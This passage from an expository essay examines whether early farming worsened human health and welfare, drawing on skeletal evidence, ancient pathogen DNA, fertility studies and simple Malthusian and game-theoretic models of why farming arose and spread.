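The healthier village has more than twice as many marked skeletons. Its rate is still higher if the children who died are left out, at 53% of adults compared with 33% in the other village. But a high rate doesn't prove good health. If 90 children in a third village fell ill and half of them died, 45% of its skeletons would also have marks.

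Wright and Yoder (2003), in *Recent progress in bioarchaeology*, describe two related difficulties. People differ in how easily they fall ill, and researchers can't see those differences. Death is also selective, so the ten-year-olds in a cemetery were probably sicker than most children of that age.

Even age at death can mislead. Suppose half of all people die at 5 and half at 55, which makes life expectancy 30 years. In a population of constant size, the average age at death in the cemetery is also 30. But if births grow by 1% a year, the people dying at 55 come from a generation about 61% as large as that of the children dying at 5. There are then 61 deaths at 55 for every 100 at 5, and the average age at death drops to 24, even though nobody's chances of survival have changed.

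This effect is too small to explain a general fall in age at death. On the population figures Karnofsky used, growth averaged about 0.03% a year between 10,000 and 7000 BC, which would lower the average age at death in this example by only about two months. Single communities could grow much faster for a while, but even 1% growth in this example would lower the average by less than the estimated seven-year fall in life expectancy at Dickson Mounds. Some of that fall probably reflects a real increase in deaths.

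### Separating survivors from the sick

Later researchers have tried to find out which skeletal marks are linked to early death. Children with porous eye sockets tend to have died younger than children without them. Among adults, that link often disappears or even reverses, presumably because those adults had survived whatever caused the damage. Studies of people who died in the Black Death suggest a similar difference between healed lesions and those still active at death, with healed ones more common in robust people. The biological anthropologists Sharon DeWitte and Samantha Yaussy reached a related conclusion in work covered by *A skeletal marker of physiological stress might indicate good, rather than poor, health* (Powell, 2016).

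In *From Optimism to Opportunity*, McFadden, Anderson and colleagues argue that the paradox is not insurmountable and that researchers should not just mention it and move on. They see promise in agent-based models, which simulate each individual. A researcher could give simulated people different risks of illness and death, then check which assumptions produce a cemetery like the real one.

The paradox remains a serious possibility for the change to farming. Rogers gives an example from the Kalahari, where mobile foragers look healthy but die younger than settled ones. If farming helped sick people survive in the same way, some of the increase in lesions would reflect better survival. This explanation is less plausible where enamel defects became much more common, as on the Nile, because it requires a large fall in child deaths with no increase in childhood illness. Even so, lesions alone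 can't rule it out.

### Germs in ancient teeth

DNA from germs avoids part of this problem because it can reveal an infection that killed someone before it marked their bones. Sikora, Canteri and colleagues (2025), in *The spatiotemporal distribution of human pathogens in ancient Eurasia*, searched for such DNA in the remains of 1,313 people, spanning about 37,000 years.

Foragers also had infections. Researchers found that one person who lived in Russia more than 11,000 years ago may have had both diphtheria and the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, and that hepatitis B was present in Siberia nearly 10,000 years ago. But they detected diseases that people catch from animals only from about 6,500 years ago. These diseases peaked about 5,000 years ago, when herders were spreading from the steppe.

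Sikora and colleagues conclude that living with livestock increased the burden of disease, but when this began is less certain. Their method misses RNA viruses and infections that leave few germs in the blood, and it found no tuberculosis. Most of the people they sampled from before about 4000 BC were foragers, so they had fewer chances to detect infections among the earliest farmers. Bahmad and colleagues cite an 8,000-year-old sheep infected with *Brucella*, a bacterium that also makes people ill. Some farmers may well have caught diseases from their animals long before 4500 BC.

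Lethal outbreaks also struck people who kept no livestock. Macleod, Seersholm and colleagues found plague DNA in 18 of 46 foragers (39%) from four cemeteries in Siberia (*Lethal plague outbreaks in Lake Baikal hunter-gatherers 5,500 years ago*, 2026). Tests on the teeth of known plague victims from medieval London had a similar detection rate of 37%, so some of the other 28 foragers may also have had plague. In the largest group, the victims died within a few decades of each other at most. Deaths peaked among children of about 8 to 11, and several graves held close relatives.

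These foragers had no domestic animals except dogs. They probably caught plague from marmots, large rodents that people hunted for meat and fur, and then passed it to one another. Farming may have made such outbreaks more frequent, but they could happen without it.

### A gene that protects against stomach viruses

Human genes provide another test. The *FUT2* gene codes for an enzyme that helps put certain sugars on the lining of the gut, and some viruses use these sugars to infect cells. In one variant of the gene, the enzyme doesn't work. For *Natural Selection of a Virus-Protective FUT2 Variant Following the Transition to Agriculture*, Nordgren, Ågren and colleagues (2025) grew gut tissue from people with different versions of the gene. Norovirus didn't multiply in tissue with two copies of the variant, and rotavirus multiplied much less than usual, but a single copy gave no protection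 against either virus.

The team then looked for the variant in 4,343 ancient European genomes. It was almost absent before 8,000 years ago, but by 6,000 years ago it made up 37% of copies of the gene. Migration caused most of this rise, because the farmers arriving from Anatolia already carried the variant at a frequency of about 31%.

Nordgren and colleagues found evidence of natural selection only in the smaller rise that followed, from 31% about 8,500 years ago to 39% about 5,600 years ago. They calculated that chance would produce such a rise less than 1% of the time, assuming an effective population of 10,000. If people inherited their two copies independently, the protected share of the population rose from about 10% to 15%.

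The calculation treats the starting frequency of 31% as exact, although it comes from only 30 early farmers and could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 51%. On the other hand, Anatolian ancestry declined slightly over the same period, which should have made the variant rarer. Selection is therefore likely but not certain. If it happened, stomach viruses were killing enough people in farming Europe, probably mostly young children, to change which genes were passed on.

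A different *FUT2* variant with similar effects is common in East Asia. Its frequency began to rise there only about 2,000 years ago, some 6,000 years after farming started.

### Which generations bore the disease burden

The first farmers probably had more tooth decay than most foragers, and in some places more gut parasites and childhood illness. The evidence for epidemics starts much later. By 4500 BC, when animal-borne diseases first appear in human DNA samples, people in southwest Asia had been farming for at least 4,000 years, or 160 generations. People in southeast and central Europe had been farming for about one or two thousand years. Even if these diseases actually appeared a thousand years earlier, the first farmers could not have foreseen them, and most of their victims had no forager ancestors within living memory.

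Late Neolithic farming populations shrank across large areas of Europe between about 3350 and 2950 BC, and plague is one possible cause. *Repeated plague infections across six generations of Neolithic Farmers* reports plague in at least 17% of 108 people from Scandinavian tombs. The infections came in three separate waves within about 120 years.

Evidence from France gives less support to plague as the main cause. Seersholm, Ramsøe and colleagues (2026), in *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin*, studied a collective tomb at Bury, north of Paris. People used it from about 3200 to 3100 BC, stopped, and began again some time after 2900 BC. The later group came largely from a different population with roots in southern France and Iberia. Forest grew back in the region between 2900 and 2500 BC, probably because people had abandoned fields and pasture.

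The earlier burials at Bury include more children and teenagers than ordinary mortality would produce. A disaster could explain this, but so could rapid population growth before the decline. Only 3 of 74 people (4%) from the earlier phase tested positive for plague. Even if the test missed infections as often as it did in medieval London, the true figure would be about 11%. The plague victims also weren't concentrated in the last generations of the families buried there.

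Exhausted soil, deforestation and failed harvests are rival explanations for the collapse, and several causes could have acted together. The collapse hit people whose ancestors had farmed the Paris Basin for about two thousand years.

### Did people die younger?

Life expectancy at birth is an average over everyone born, so deaths in childhood lower it greatly. Sikora and colleagues write that until about 1850, at least a quarter of all children died before their first birthday and around another quarter died before they turned 15. If half of a population dies at an average age of 3 and the other half at 60, life expectancy is about 32, though few people die near that age.

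Recent foragers could therefore have a life expectancy of about 35 even though many of them reached old age. In 2007, Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan compared death rates in small-scale societies and found that adults commonly lived to around 70. Their records cover recent foragers and people who combined foraging with gardening, some of whom had access to medicine or had suffered from introduced diseases. No similar records exist for Neolithic farmers, so comparing the figure of 35 with an estimate from a Neolithic cemetery would mix two very different kinds of data.

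Cemeteries from before and after farming are easier to compare with each other, but the results are mixed. Life expectancy appears to have fallen at Dickson Mounds. In the southern Levant, the average age at death fell for women and rose for men, according to *Demographic, biological and cultural aspects of the neolithic revolution*. More frequent births could have made women's lives more dangerous. Villages may also have become more likely to bury older men where archaeologists would later find them. Farming plausibly shortened lives in some places, but nobody has shown that it did so in general.

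### Violence in camps and towns

Rogers links farming to more violence, since larger populations compete for land and food. In the Levant, however, Dienekes reports skull injuries in 9 of 54 Natufian hunter-gatherers but 1 of 34 farmers. A difference this large would occur by chance about one time in twenty, and if two or three more farmers had been injured, chance could easily have explained it.

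Çatalhöyük was far more violent. Of 93 skulls that Larsen and colleagues describe, 25 had healed fractures, and 12 of these people had been hit more than once. The dents match hard clay balls found around the site, which people could have thrown with slings. Slightly more women than men had these injuries. Many of the women were hit on the top or back of the head, so they were probably not facing their attackers.

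*A Community in Life and Death* reports only one possible violent skull injury at Alto de Reinoso, a later Neolithic tomb in Spain, and describes the rate as low, as expected for the period.

None of these figures measures the rate of violent death, because people with healed fractures survived their injuries and a fatal arrow wound may leave no mark on bone. Karnofsky's estimate that settled societies had perhaps twice the rate of violent death of mobile foragers relies on other kinds of evidence and can't be confirmed or refuted from these skeletons. At Çatalhöyük, injuries seem to have been most common when the town was most crowded. Larsen and colleagues suspect that crowding increased conflict there, but note that the amount of violence varied widely among other crowded communities.

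## How population growth used up the extra food

Many early farmers were shorter than foragers or ill more often, yet farming populations grew much faster. Both can be true if the extra food fed more people instead of feeding each person better. This would require births to rise when food was plentiful, and land to be scarce enough that each extra worker added less food than the one before.

### Why births came closer together

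Without contraception, women have more children when the gaps between births are shorter. *Explaining the Neolithic Demographic Transition* (Bocquet-Appel, 2008) attributes the length of these gaps mainly to the mother's energy balance. Breastfeeding uses a lot of energy, and a mother becomes fertile again only after about three or four months of taking in more energy than she uses. Many societies also forbid sex for some time after a birth.

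Farming could shorten the time between births because grain, lentils and peas supplied more energy than game and fish, and because women in permanent villages no longer had to carry small children over long distances. If births were three years apart instead of four, a woman who had her first child at 18 and her last at 42 would have nine children instead of seven.

The Nunamiut of northern Alaska went through a similar change when they settled between 1950 and 1965. Their birth rate rose sharply within a generation, and it was higher in years when they imported more cereals. Bocquet-Appel also compared 172 Native American societies and found denser populations where people moved less and ate more farmed food. This comparison is weaker evidence, because farming lets more people live on the same land even if women have no more children.

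Customs that restricted sex after childbirth partly held births down. In Bocquet-Appel's figures, 45% of 161 settled farming societies forbade sex for at least a year after a birth, compared with 25% of 40 mobile foraging societies.

### Evidence of more births in cemeteries

The Neolithic demographic transition is the rise in births that accompanied farming, followed by a rise in deaths. Researchers infer it from skeletons by dividing the number of people who died between the ages of 5 and 19 by the number who died at 5 or older. A high ratio suggests a growing population, because young people make up a larger share of the dead when a population is growing. The ratio leaves out younger children, whose bones often decay.

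Bocquet-Appel and Dubouloz found that this share rose from about 20% to 30% over 500 to 700 years in European cemeteries. In a worldwide set of 138 cemeteries, it was 22.3% for mobile foragers and 25.4% for farmers. That difference is smaller, but with nearly 20,000 skeletons it is very unlikely to be due to chance. *Testing the hypothesis of a worldwide Neolithic demographic transition* reports supporting evidence from 62 cemeteries in North America.

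Bocquet-Appel estimates that yearly births rose from about 40 to 53 per 1,000 people over roughly a thousand years. *When the world's population took off* puts the increase at about two births per woman.

These estimates infer births from deaths, so more deaths among teenagers would have raised the ratio without any extra births. Radiocarbon dates offer a separate check, because larger populations leave more remains that archaeologists can date. Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014) used both methods in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* and found that populations grew faster after farming arrived. The two sets of results were correlated.

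Deaths must have risen too, because with 53 births and 40 deaths per 1,000 people a year, a population would double every 55 years and grow more than 300,000-fold in a thousand years. *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* describes an initial stage of growth at 1 to 2% a year, which ended when deaths caught up with births. The likely causes of the rise in deaths include infections, a poorer diet, less breastfeeding and harder work.

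In a population of constant size, life expectancy is one divided by the birth rate. If deaths rose all the way to 53 per 1,000, life expectancy would have fallen from about 25 years to 19. This is close to Armelagos's estimate for Dickson Mounds, although both calculations rely on ages at death in cemeteries.

### Settled and mobile families in the Philippines

The Agta are foragers in the Philippines. Some of their camps move often, others have become permanent, and some families grow crops. *Reproductive trade-offs in extant hunter-gatherers* (Page, Viguier and colleagues, 2016) reports blood tests of 345 Agta, which showed more viral and worm infections in settled camps. Child mortality was about 63% higher in permanent camps than in temporary ones. But women who settled or farmed had more births, and enough of their children survived to give them larger families.

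This requires a substantial rise in births. For example, if 25% of children died in temporary camps and the death rate was 63% higher in permanent ones, about 41% would die there. Mothers in permanent camps would then need 27% more births to raise the same number of children.

Page and colleagues argue that the same pattern, in which women have more births but a smaller share of children survive, could explain why Neolithic populations grew as health worsened. But the Agta are an imperfect guide to the Neolithic because officials and missionaries have long pressed them to settle, and they face discrimination and competition for the forest's resources. Some of the illness in settled camps may come from these pressures or from closer contact with towns.

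More births don't guarantee growth either. An older article from Cultural Survival, an organisation that supports indigenous peoples, describes an Agta population in which women averaged 7.3 births, but child mortality was 46% and the population was shrinking by 0.3% a year.

In *Women's subsistence strategies predict fertility across cultures, but context matters*, Page, Ringen and colleagues (2024) looked for a link between farming and births among 10,250 women in 27 small-scale societies. They estimated 4.6 births per woman in foraging societies, 5.6 in societies with simple farming and 4.1 in those with intensive farming, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Within societies, though, women who farmed more tended to have more children, with 0.33 more births for an increase of one standard deviation in the share of work spent on farming.

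The 2024 results support a link between farming and births, but the link varies a good deal from place to place. They can't confirm that births rose by two per woman in the Neolithic, partly because schooling and paid work now lower births in many of the societies studied.

### How the body divides its energy

The way bodies use energy is another reason a society can have more food but shorter people. Wells and Stock (2020), in *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, divide the body's uses of energy into growth, maintenance, reproduction and defence against threats such as infection. They propose that farmers had more energy overall but used more of it for reproduction and fighting infection, which left less for growth and maintenance.

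Studies of living people support parts of this account. Shuar children in Ecuador use about 20% more energy at rest than children in industrialised countries because their immune systems are constantly active. Even mildly raised immune activity halved their growth rate. Among the Tsimané of Bolivia, women who had more children at shorter intervals had weaker bones, though women in rich countries may regain the bone they lose during breastfeeding. The evidence that childbearing shortens women's lives is less consistent.

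Natural selection favours whatever leaves more surviving descendants, even if it makes people less healthy. If Wells and Stock are right, health could have worsened as soon as births and infections increased, while food was still plentiful. By contrast, if land shortage were the only cause, people would have been well fed at first and poorly fed later.

### A model of farming and population

In a Malthusian economy, population grows when incomes rise, until incomes fall back. The name comes from Thomas Malthus, who wrote about population in 1798. A simple model with invented numbers shows how such an economy could respond to farming.

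Let A be the level of technology, N the population and y income per head, which in an early society is mostly food:

y = A/√N

If the population quadruples with no change in technology, each person has half as much. Income also affects yearly births and deaths per person:

births = 0.03 + 0.01y

deaths = 0.05 − 0.01y

Before farming, A and N are both 1, so income is 1. Each year there are 40 births and 40 deaths per 1,000 people, so the population stays constant. If income rises above 1, births exceed deaths and the population grows until income returns to 1. If income falls below 1, the population shrinks until income recovers.

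Now suppose that farming doubles A, and that shorter gaps between births add 0.004 to the birth rate at every level of income. Income immediately doubles to 2. With 54 births and 30 deaths per 1,000, the population begins to grow by 2.4% a year. At any later time, its growth rate is

births − deaths = 0.02(y − 0.8)

Growth therefore stops only when income reaches 0.8. Because income depends on the square root of population, it falls by about 0.5% each time the population grows by 1%. After t years, income is

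y = 0.8 / (1 − 0.6e^(−0.008t))

| Years after the change | Income per head | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Before farming | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 1.34 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 3.3 |
| 137 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| 200 | 0.91 | 4.8 |
| 300 | 0.85 | 5.6 |
| Long run | 0.80 | 6.25 |

The first five generations or so are better off than the foragers were, and later generations are worse off. In the long run the society produces five times as much food as before, but 6.25 times as many people share it.

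Later generations became permanently poorer because the birth rate was higher at each level of income. With better technology alone, income would have returned to 1, with four times as many people.

Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, reach a similar result by a different route. In their model, parents spend a fixed share of their income on children. The population is constant when each adult raises one child, so

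long-run income = cost of raising a child / share of income spent on children

Technology doesn't appear in this formula. If farming reduced the resources needed to raise a child by 20%, perhaps because mothers no longer had to carry their children as far, long-run income would fall by 20%.

The dates in the worked example depend on the invented numbers. If births and deaths responded only half as strongly to income, the early gain would last about 187 years, but income would then settle at 0.6. The gain would still come before the loss.

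### Why slow innovation removes the early gain

The example treats farming as a sudden invention, whereas domestication took thousands of years. Suppose instead that A grows at a steady yearly rate a, while the birth rate is higher from the start. Income then grows at the yearly rate

a − 0.01(y − 0.8)

Starting from an income of 1, people become better off only if a, the growth rate of technology, is greater than 0.2% a year, a rate at which technology doubles in about 350 years. If technology takes 2,000 years to double, a is only about 0.035% a year, and population growth outpaces it from the beginning. Income drops to about 0.85 within three centuries, and no generation is better off than the foragers were.

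If the extra births also build up gradually over the 2,000 years, income can rise at first to a peak about 2% above the foragers' level, before falling below that level after roughly 440 years. Few people would notice a 2% gain spread over several generations.

The world's population grew by only about 0.03% a year between 10,000 and 7000 BC, which fits this version better than the sudden one. At that rate, income in the model would be within about 2% of its long-run level.

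Farmers who moved into Europe brought domestic crops and animals and found land with few people on it. According to *Evolutionary Demography and the Population History of the European Early Neolithic* (Shennan, 2009), the first farmers in central Europe quickly reached the number the local land could support, and their population later collapsed.

Diamond's account of early plenty is therefore more plausible for migrants on new land than for the people of southwest Asia who first domesticated crops. A family in southwest Asia could still gain by planting more than its neighbours, even if families ended up no better fed once they all did the same.

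### What disease changes

In a Malthusian economy, disease leaves fewer people to share the land, so the survivors have more food each. The table shows where the model settles if farming also adds 0.004 to the death rate at every level of income.

| | Income per head | Population | Births and deaths per 1,000 | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before farming | 1.0 | 1.0 | 40 | 25.0 |
| Better technology only | 1.0 | 4.0 | 40 | 25.0 |
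| With extra births | 0.8 | 6.25 | 42 | 23.8 |
| With extra disease | 1.2 | 2.8 | 42 | 23.8 |
| With extra births and disease | 1.0 | 4.0 | 44 | 22.7 |

When farming brings both extra births and extra disease, people end up with as much food each as the foragers had but die younger. Someone comparing only incomes would wrongly conclude that nothing had changed for them. The extra infections could also stunt their growth.

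Ashraf and Galor use the Black Death of 1348 to 1350 as an example of the same process. In their model, such an epidemic raises the survivors' income until the population recovers. DNA from ancient germs suggests that epidemics became common only thousands of years after farming began. If so, they may have eased the shortage of land for later farmers by killing a great many people.

### How well the model fits history

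In a Malthusian economy, better technology increases the population but has little lasting effect on income. To test this for the years before 1500, Ashraf and Galor needed a measure of technology that did not depend on population. They used the number of years since people in each country took up farming, because places that started earlier generally had more advanced technology by the Middle Ages.

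Across 147 countries, a farming history 1% longer went with a population about 1.1% denser in 1500. Some other advantage could have led both to early farming and to a dense population, so a second estimate also used the number of local wild species that people could domesticate. That number should have affected later density only by making farming start earlier. The second estimate was about 2.1%.

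Income estimates for 1500 exist for only 31 countries. Among these, a 1% longer farming history went with 1.34% higher population density but only 0.16% higher income. At those rates, a country that had farmed for twice as long as another would have had about 2.5 times the population density and 12% higher income. The income difference could easily be due to chance, but the sample is so small that the data also fit an income about a third higher for the country that had farmed twice as long.

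The income figures may also be unreliable. They come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, and the test would be circular if he had filled gaps by assuming that incomes stood still. He denied doing so. When Ashraf and Galor gave more weight to the better-documented countries, the effects on income remained small, although the effect for the year 1000 came close to statistical significance.

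The economist Ester Boserup argued that technology depends partly on population, because growing populations push people to find better ways to produce food. Michael Kremer later found that the world's population had grown faster as it became larger, as one would expect if more people produce more new ideas. This feedback can make technology improve faster over time, but it need not raise incomes while population keeps pace with technology.

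Italy's prehistory fits the simple model less well. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* uses 5,263 radiocarbon dates to trace Italy's population. The population rose from about 6100 BC, when farming arrived, peaked around 5500 BC and then declined for about a thousand years. People were shortest near the end of that decline. If a shortage of land had been the only problem, the smaller population should have been better fed and begun to grow taller sooner. Poorer soil or more disease could explain why it didn't.

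The comparison between countries supports the claim that population growth absorbed most of the gains from technology. It can't show that farmers became poorer than foragers, because it compares societies that had all been farming for a long time. In the model, a lasting loss of income requires more births at each level of income. The cemetery evidence for such a rise in births is good but indirect.

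### What ended the pattern after 1800

The Malthusian pattern depends on population growing when living standards rise, and on land being fixed, so that each extra worker produces less. Both conditions weakened after 1800. Coal supplied energy that people had previously got from wood and working animals, and artificial fertiliser later let the same fields feed many more people.

Technology also began to improve much faster. Ashraf and Galor estimate that income per head has risen about tenfold over the past two centuries. The world's population grew about sevenfold over the same period. In the worked example, A would have to grow by about 1.6% a year, doubling about every 42 years, to produce both increases.

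Even this pace would not have kept income rising if births and deaths had continued to respond to income as they do in the model. Population growth would have risen above 3% a year, and income would have levelled off at about three times its starting level. For income to keep growing, births had to stop rising with it. A similar problem could arise if AI workers could be copied as fast as output grew.

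Schooling helps explain why births fell. Parents who need to educate their children spend more on each one and may choose to have fewer. Among the women that Page, Ringen and colleagues studied, one standard deviation more years of education was associated with 0.47 fewer births. Women who lived in towns or did more paid work also had fewer children. In Ashraf and Galor's formula, long-run income rises when children cost more to raise and falls if farming makes them cheaper to raise.

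Contraception allowed births to fall quickly. The Nunamiut birth rate rose when they settled, then fell sharply once they began to use contraception.

In most countries the change took longer, because deaths fell well before births did. The population of England and Wales doubled between 1801 and 1851, and British families did not become much smaller until the 1870s. The first generations of industrial workers therefore lived through faster technological progress while the population was still growing rapidly.

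## Why people took up farming and did not go back

Population growth can explain why later farmers lost any early gains, but not why anyone began to farm. Foragers had to be experts on the plants and animals they lived on, so ignorance probably wasn't what kept them from farming for so long. The economists Bowles and Choi (2019) point out in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property* that nearly every human group was free to try cultivation after the last Ice Age, yet perhaps a dozen at most took up farming independently. Any explanation has to account for both why so few groups started farming and why it later spread across most of the world.

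### Food per hour of work

Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, found that growing cereals returned 1,041 kilocalories per hour of work, about 63% of the 1,662 returned by foraging. The study compared 15 cereal crops grown with hand tools with the food that five foraging populations obtained, including time spent processing food and allowing for seed and for grain lost in storage. This is evidence against the simplest explanation for why people took up farming, which is that it produced more food for the same work.

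All these figures come from recent or historical people, and most of the likely errors favour the farmers. Many of these farmers had metal tools and crops that earlier farmers had improved over thousands of years. About 76% of a harvest of domestic einkorn, a kind of wheat, is edible, compared with 46% for wild einkorn. Recent foragers mostly live on land that farmers didn't want. But the first farmers probably had more land than recent ones, so Bowles raised the farming figures by about 8% to allow for this. The size of the gap is still uncertain because the five foraging populations differed widely.

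*The energetics of uniquely human subsistence strategies* finds that small-scale farming returns more energy per hour than foraging, and that working time differs little between the two. It combines detailed data on the Hadza and the Tsimané with data from a larger set of societies. According to UC Santa Barbara, people who mix farming with foraging get two or three times as much energy as foragers.

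Part of the disagreement may come from differences between crops. Bowles counted only cereals, which take a lot of processing, and accepts that other early crops might have done better. Farming may have been more productive than foraging from the start in New Guinea, where people grew yams, bananas and taro, but not in southwest Asia, where they grew wheat and barley. For the first cereal farmers, Bowles's lower figure is the safer estimate, because their tools and crops were worse than those in the modern data.

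Even if farming yielded less food per hour than foraging on average, planting a little could still make sense. Suppose a family forages 2,500 kilocalories an hour in the best third of its foraging hours, 1,700 in the middle third and 800 in the worst third, for an average of about 1,670. If growing grain on the nearest plot yields 1,000 an hour, the family gets more food by replacing the worst third of its foraging hours with farming, but would get less by replacing any of the others.

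This fits the slow beginnings of cereal use, but it doesn't explain why so many societies later came to live almost entirely on farming. *Wild cereal harvesting ca. 14,000 years ago at Jeftelik (Western Syria)* reports that people there cut wild cereals with sickles, but that this was a minor part of their plant gathering. Of 870 small-scale societies in data that Bowles and Choi use, 23% got at least 85% of their food from crops and herds, and another 23% got 15% or less.

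### Lost leisure among the Agta

Among the Agta of the Philippines, settled families had more births but also more child deaths. Dyble, Thorley and colleagues studied the Agta's working hours in *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time* (2019), recording what 359 people in ten camps were doing at four times each day. The share of work outside the camp that was not foraging ranged from zero to 80% across the camps, and most of this other work was farming.

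On average, adults had about 35% of daylight hours free. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of outside work that wasn't foraging, women's leisure fell by about 2.8 points. Men's fell by 0.9 points, which could be due to chance. The University of Cambridge puts outside work at about 30 hours a week for people who mainly farmed and 20 for foragers. It also reports that women in the camps that farmed most had half as much leisure as women in camps that only foraged.

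Dyble and colleagues suggest that women can take on farm work more easily than hunting or fishing, which may require years of experience. But few Agta own the rice fields where they work, so some of the lost leisure may reflect the terms of working for others. Agta foragers also trade about half of their meat and fish, often for rice with 2.5 to 3.5 times as many calories, which foragers could not do before farming existed.

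*Hunter-Gatherer Energetics and Human Obesity* reports that traditional farmers use more energy a day than Hadza foragers, which is separate evidence that farming is harder work. The paper suggests that early farmers may have accepted the extra work in return for a more secure food supply.

### Crops that a family could keep

About half a century ago, two men from the Batek, a foraging people in Malaysia, planted rice. Their companions harvested it and shared it with the whole group, as custom required for any large amount of food, and the two men gave up. In a camp of 30 people who share equally, someone who plants alone does all the work and eats one thirtieth of the crop.

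Bowles and Choi think this problem kept most foragers from farming, and that private property had to come first. It is hard to establish ownership of food spread across a large area, and a family can guard a field and a granary far more easily than a hunting ground. Foragers thought to resemble those of the late Ice Age used about 60 square kilometres for every five people. In early Neolithic Europe, one hectare of wheat could supply more than two-thirds of the calories a family of five needed.

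In their model, people can either share what they produce or keep what they possess and respect what others possess. Someone who tries to keep food while everyone else expects to share gets into constant disputes. Once enough people respect possession, others gain by doing the same, and the custom spreads. Crops, herds and permanent houses make it clearer who owns what, so fewer people have to change their behaviour before the custom can spread. Farming can be worthwhile because it reduces conflict over food, even if it produces less food per hour of work.

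In an earlier version of the theory, which the Santa Fe Institute (2013) summarised, farming and property developed together, each dependent on the other. In the later version, property came first. Possible examples are the settled foragers of Abu Hureyra in Syria, and the fishing people of Huaca Prieta in Peru, who probably owned nets and stores before they grew lima beans and avocados.

Property alone wasn't enough to make people farm, since Native Californians owned boats, stores and fishing gear and still didn't. But Bowles and Choi think the absence of property explains why Aboriginal Australians never farmed land that suited several crops grown in nearby New Guinea.

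The theory is hard to test, since ownership leaves few clear traces. The model also relies on enough people changing their behaviour by chance, which would take implausibly long in a community of a hundred families. Bowles and Choi suggest that such communities may have discussed the change and agreed on it.

### Storing food for the lean season

Matranga (2024) argues in *The Ant and the Grasshopper* that people first settled in order to store food, and that settled life later made farming easier to develop. By about 12,000 years ago, changes in the Earth's orbit had made the seasons more extreme. Where food was plentiful for half the year and scarce for the other half, being able to store food could be more valuable than being free to move.

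In Matranga's model, a band can stay on a hill all year or spend the winter in a valley. The hill provides 1 + σ units of food in summer and 1 − σ in winter, where σ measures how seasonal the climate is. The valley provides γ more than the hill in winter. A mobile band therefore eats 1 + σ in summer and 1 − σ + γ in winter. A settled band gives up the valley's extra food but stores its summer surplus, so it eats 1 unit in each season.

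A missed meal does more harm when food is short than an extra meal does good when food is plentiful. The model captures this by adding the logarithms of food eaten in the two seasons. Settling is then better when

(1 + σ)(1 − σ + γ) < 1

If γ is 0.2 and σ is 0.3, the left side is 1.17 and the band stays mobile. If σ rises to 0.6, a mobile band would eat 1.6 units in summer but only 0.6 in winter. The left side drops to 0.96, so the band prefers to settle, even though it will eat 9% less over the year. Settling could therefore be a good choice even if it left the band's members shorter than their ancestors.

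In each of seven regions where people invented farming, Matranga tested four predictions, including that people settled and stored food before they farmed. The evidence supported the predictions in 22 of the 28 cases. In Mexico and Central America, however, people adopted some farming before they settled or stored much food.

Matranga finds that, across the world, places with an 8°C larger temperature gap between summer and winter took up farming about 1,500 years earlier. That link mostly disappears in comparisons limited to nearby places, though seasonal rainfall still matters.

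Storage protects people from a predictable winter better than from a failed harvest. Bowles estimates that variation between years hurt farmers as much as losing 8% of their food, and foragers only as much as losing 2%, because foragers ate many more species. The evidence from skeletons is also ambiguous. Growth arrest lines form in bone when a child's growth stops and restarts, and Matranga cites a lack of them as evidence that farmers had a steadier diet. But enamel defects became more common on the Nile when farming began, although infection may explain that increase.

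### Shortages of wild food

Foragers may have turned to crops because wild food was running out. As a population becomes denser, each extra hour of foraging yields less, while early farmers with plenty of land could expect fairly constant returns. *Spread of the cycles* describes a critical population density above which some farming becomes worthwhile.

The timing fits poorly in southwest Asia. According to Bowles and Choi, burials suggest that the population of the Levant had been stable or falling for almost eight centuries before farming. The climate was also becoming more favourable for plants. A cold period ended about 11,700 years ago, some two centuries before the first domestic crops, though people may already have been growing wild ones.

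A local shortage fits this evidence more easily. People who had settled in one place could hunt out the surrounding game while the regional population stayed the same. In WWNO's *Why Humans Took Up Farming* (2013), Bowles describes settled foragers who did not return to mobile life as game dwindled.

### How two groups can both lose by farming

Once some groups farmed, neighbours who kept foraging could lose land to them. In a simple example with invented numbers, two neighbouring groups can each forage or farm. Farming lowers each person's welfare by 3 points through harder work and illness. If only one group farms, it grows larger and takes land from the other, which raises each farmer's welfare by 5 points and lowers each forager's by 5. If both farm, neither gains land. The table shows welfare per person in one group.

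| | Its neighbour forages | Its neighbour farms |
|---|---|---|
| The group forages | 10 | 5 |
| The group farms | 12 | 7 |

A group gets 12 from farming and 10 from foraging if its neighbour forages, and 7 from farming and 5 from foraging if its neighbour farms. Each group is therefore better off farming whatever its neighbour does, but when both farm they get 7 each, compared with 10 each if both forage. Both would prefer an agreement to keep foraging, but each could gain by breaking it.

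More generally, if farming lowers a group's welfare by c and the land at stake is worth t, farming is the better choice for each group whenever t is greater than c. Both groups then farm, and both end up worse off by c. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and rival AI developers could face a similar one.

Farming could have spread without the groups understanding any of this. The extra work began in the first season, while a larger population took generations to build up. Groups that farmed for some other reason could have outgrown and replaced those that didn't farm. Bowles adds that grain stores and herds were worth raiding, which gave farmers a reason to arm themselves, and their numbers then helped them take land.

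The game explains the spread of farming better than its origin, because the first farmers had no advantage in numbers. If t were only 2, both groups would do better to keep foraging. The game fits much of Europe, where farmers advanced and very few foragers took up farming. On the Baltic coast, however, fishing and hunting were productive enough that farming had little appeal at first.

### States that held farmers in place

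The political scientist James Scott argues in *Against the Grain* that early states used force to keep people growing grain. Rulers lived on the surplus, but their subjects could often escape to land outside the state. According to *Review of Against the Grain*, states responded by building barriers and capturing slaves in war. Wikipedia's article on the book mentions six laws in the Code of Hammurabi, from ancient Babylon, that were meant to discourage people from fleeing.

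States came far too late to explain why people began to farm. Bowles and Choi date the first domestic crops in southwest Asia to 11,500 years ago and the first state there to 5,500 years ago. In highland New Guinea, people farmed for more than 7,000 years without a state.

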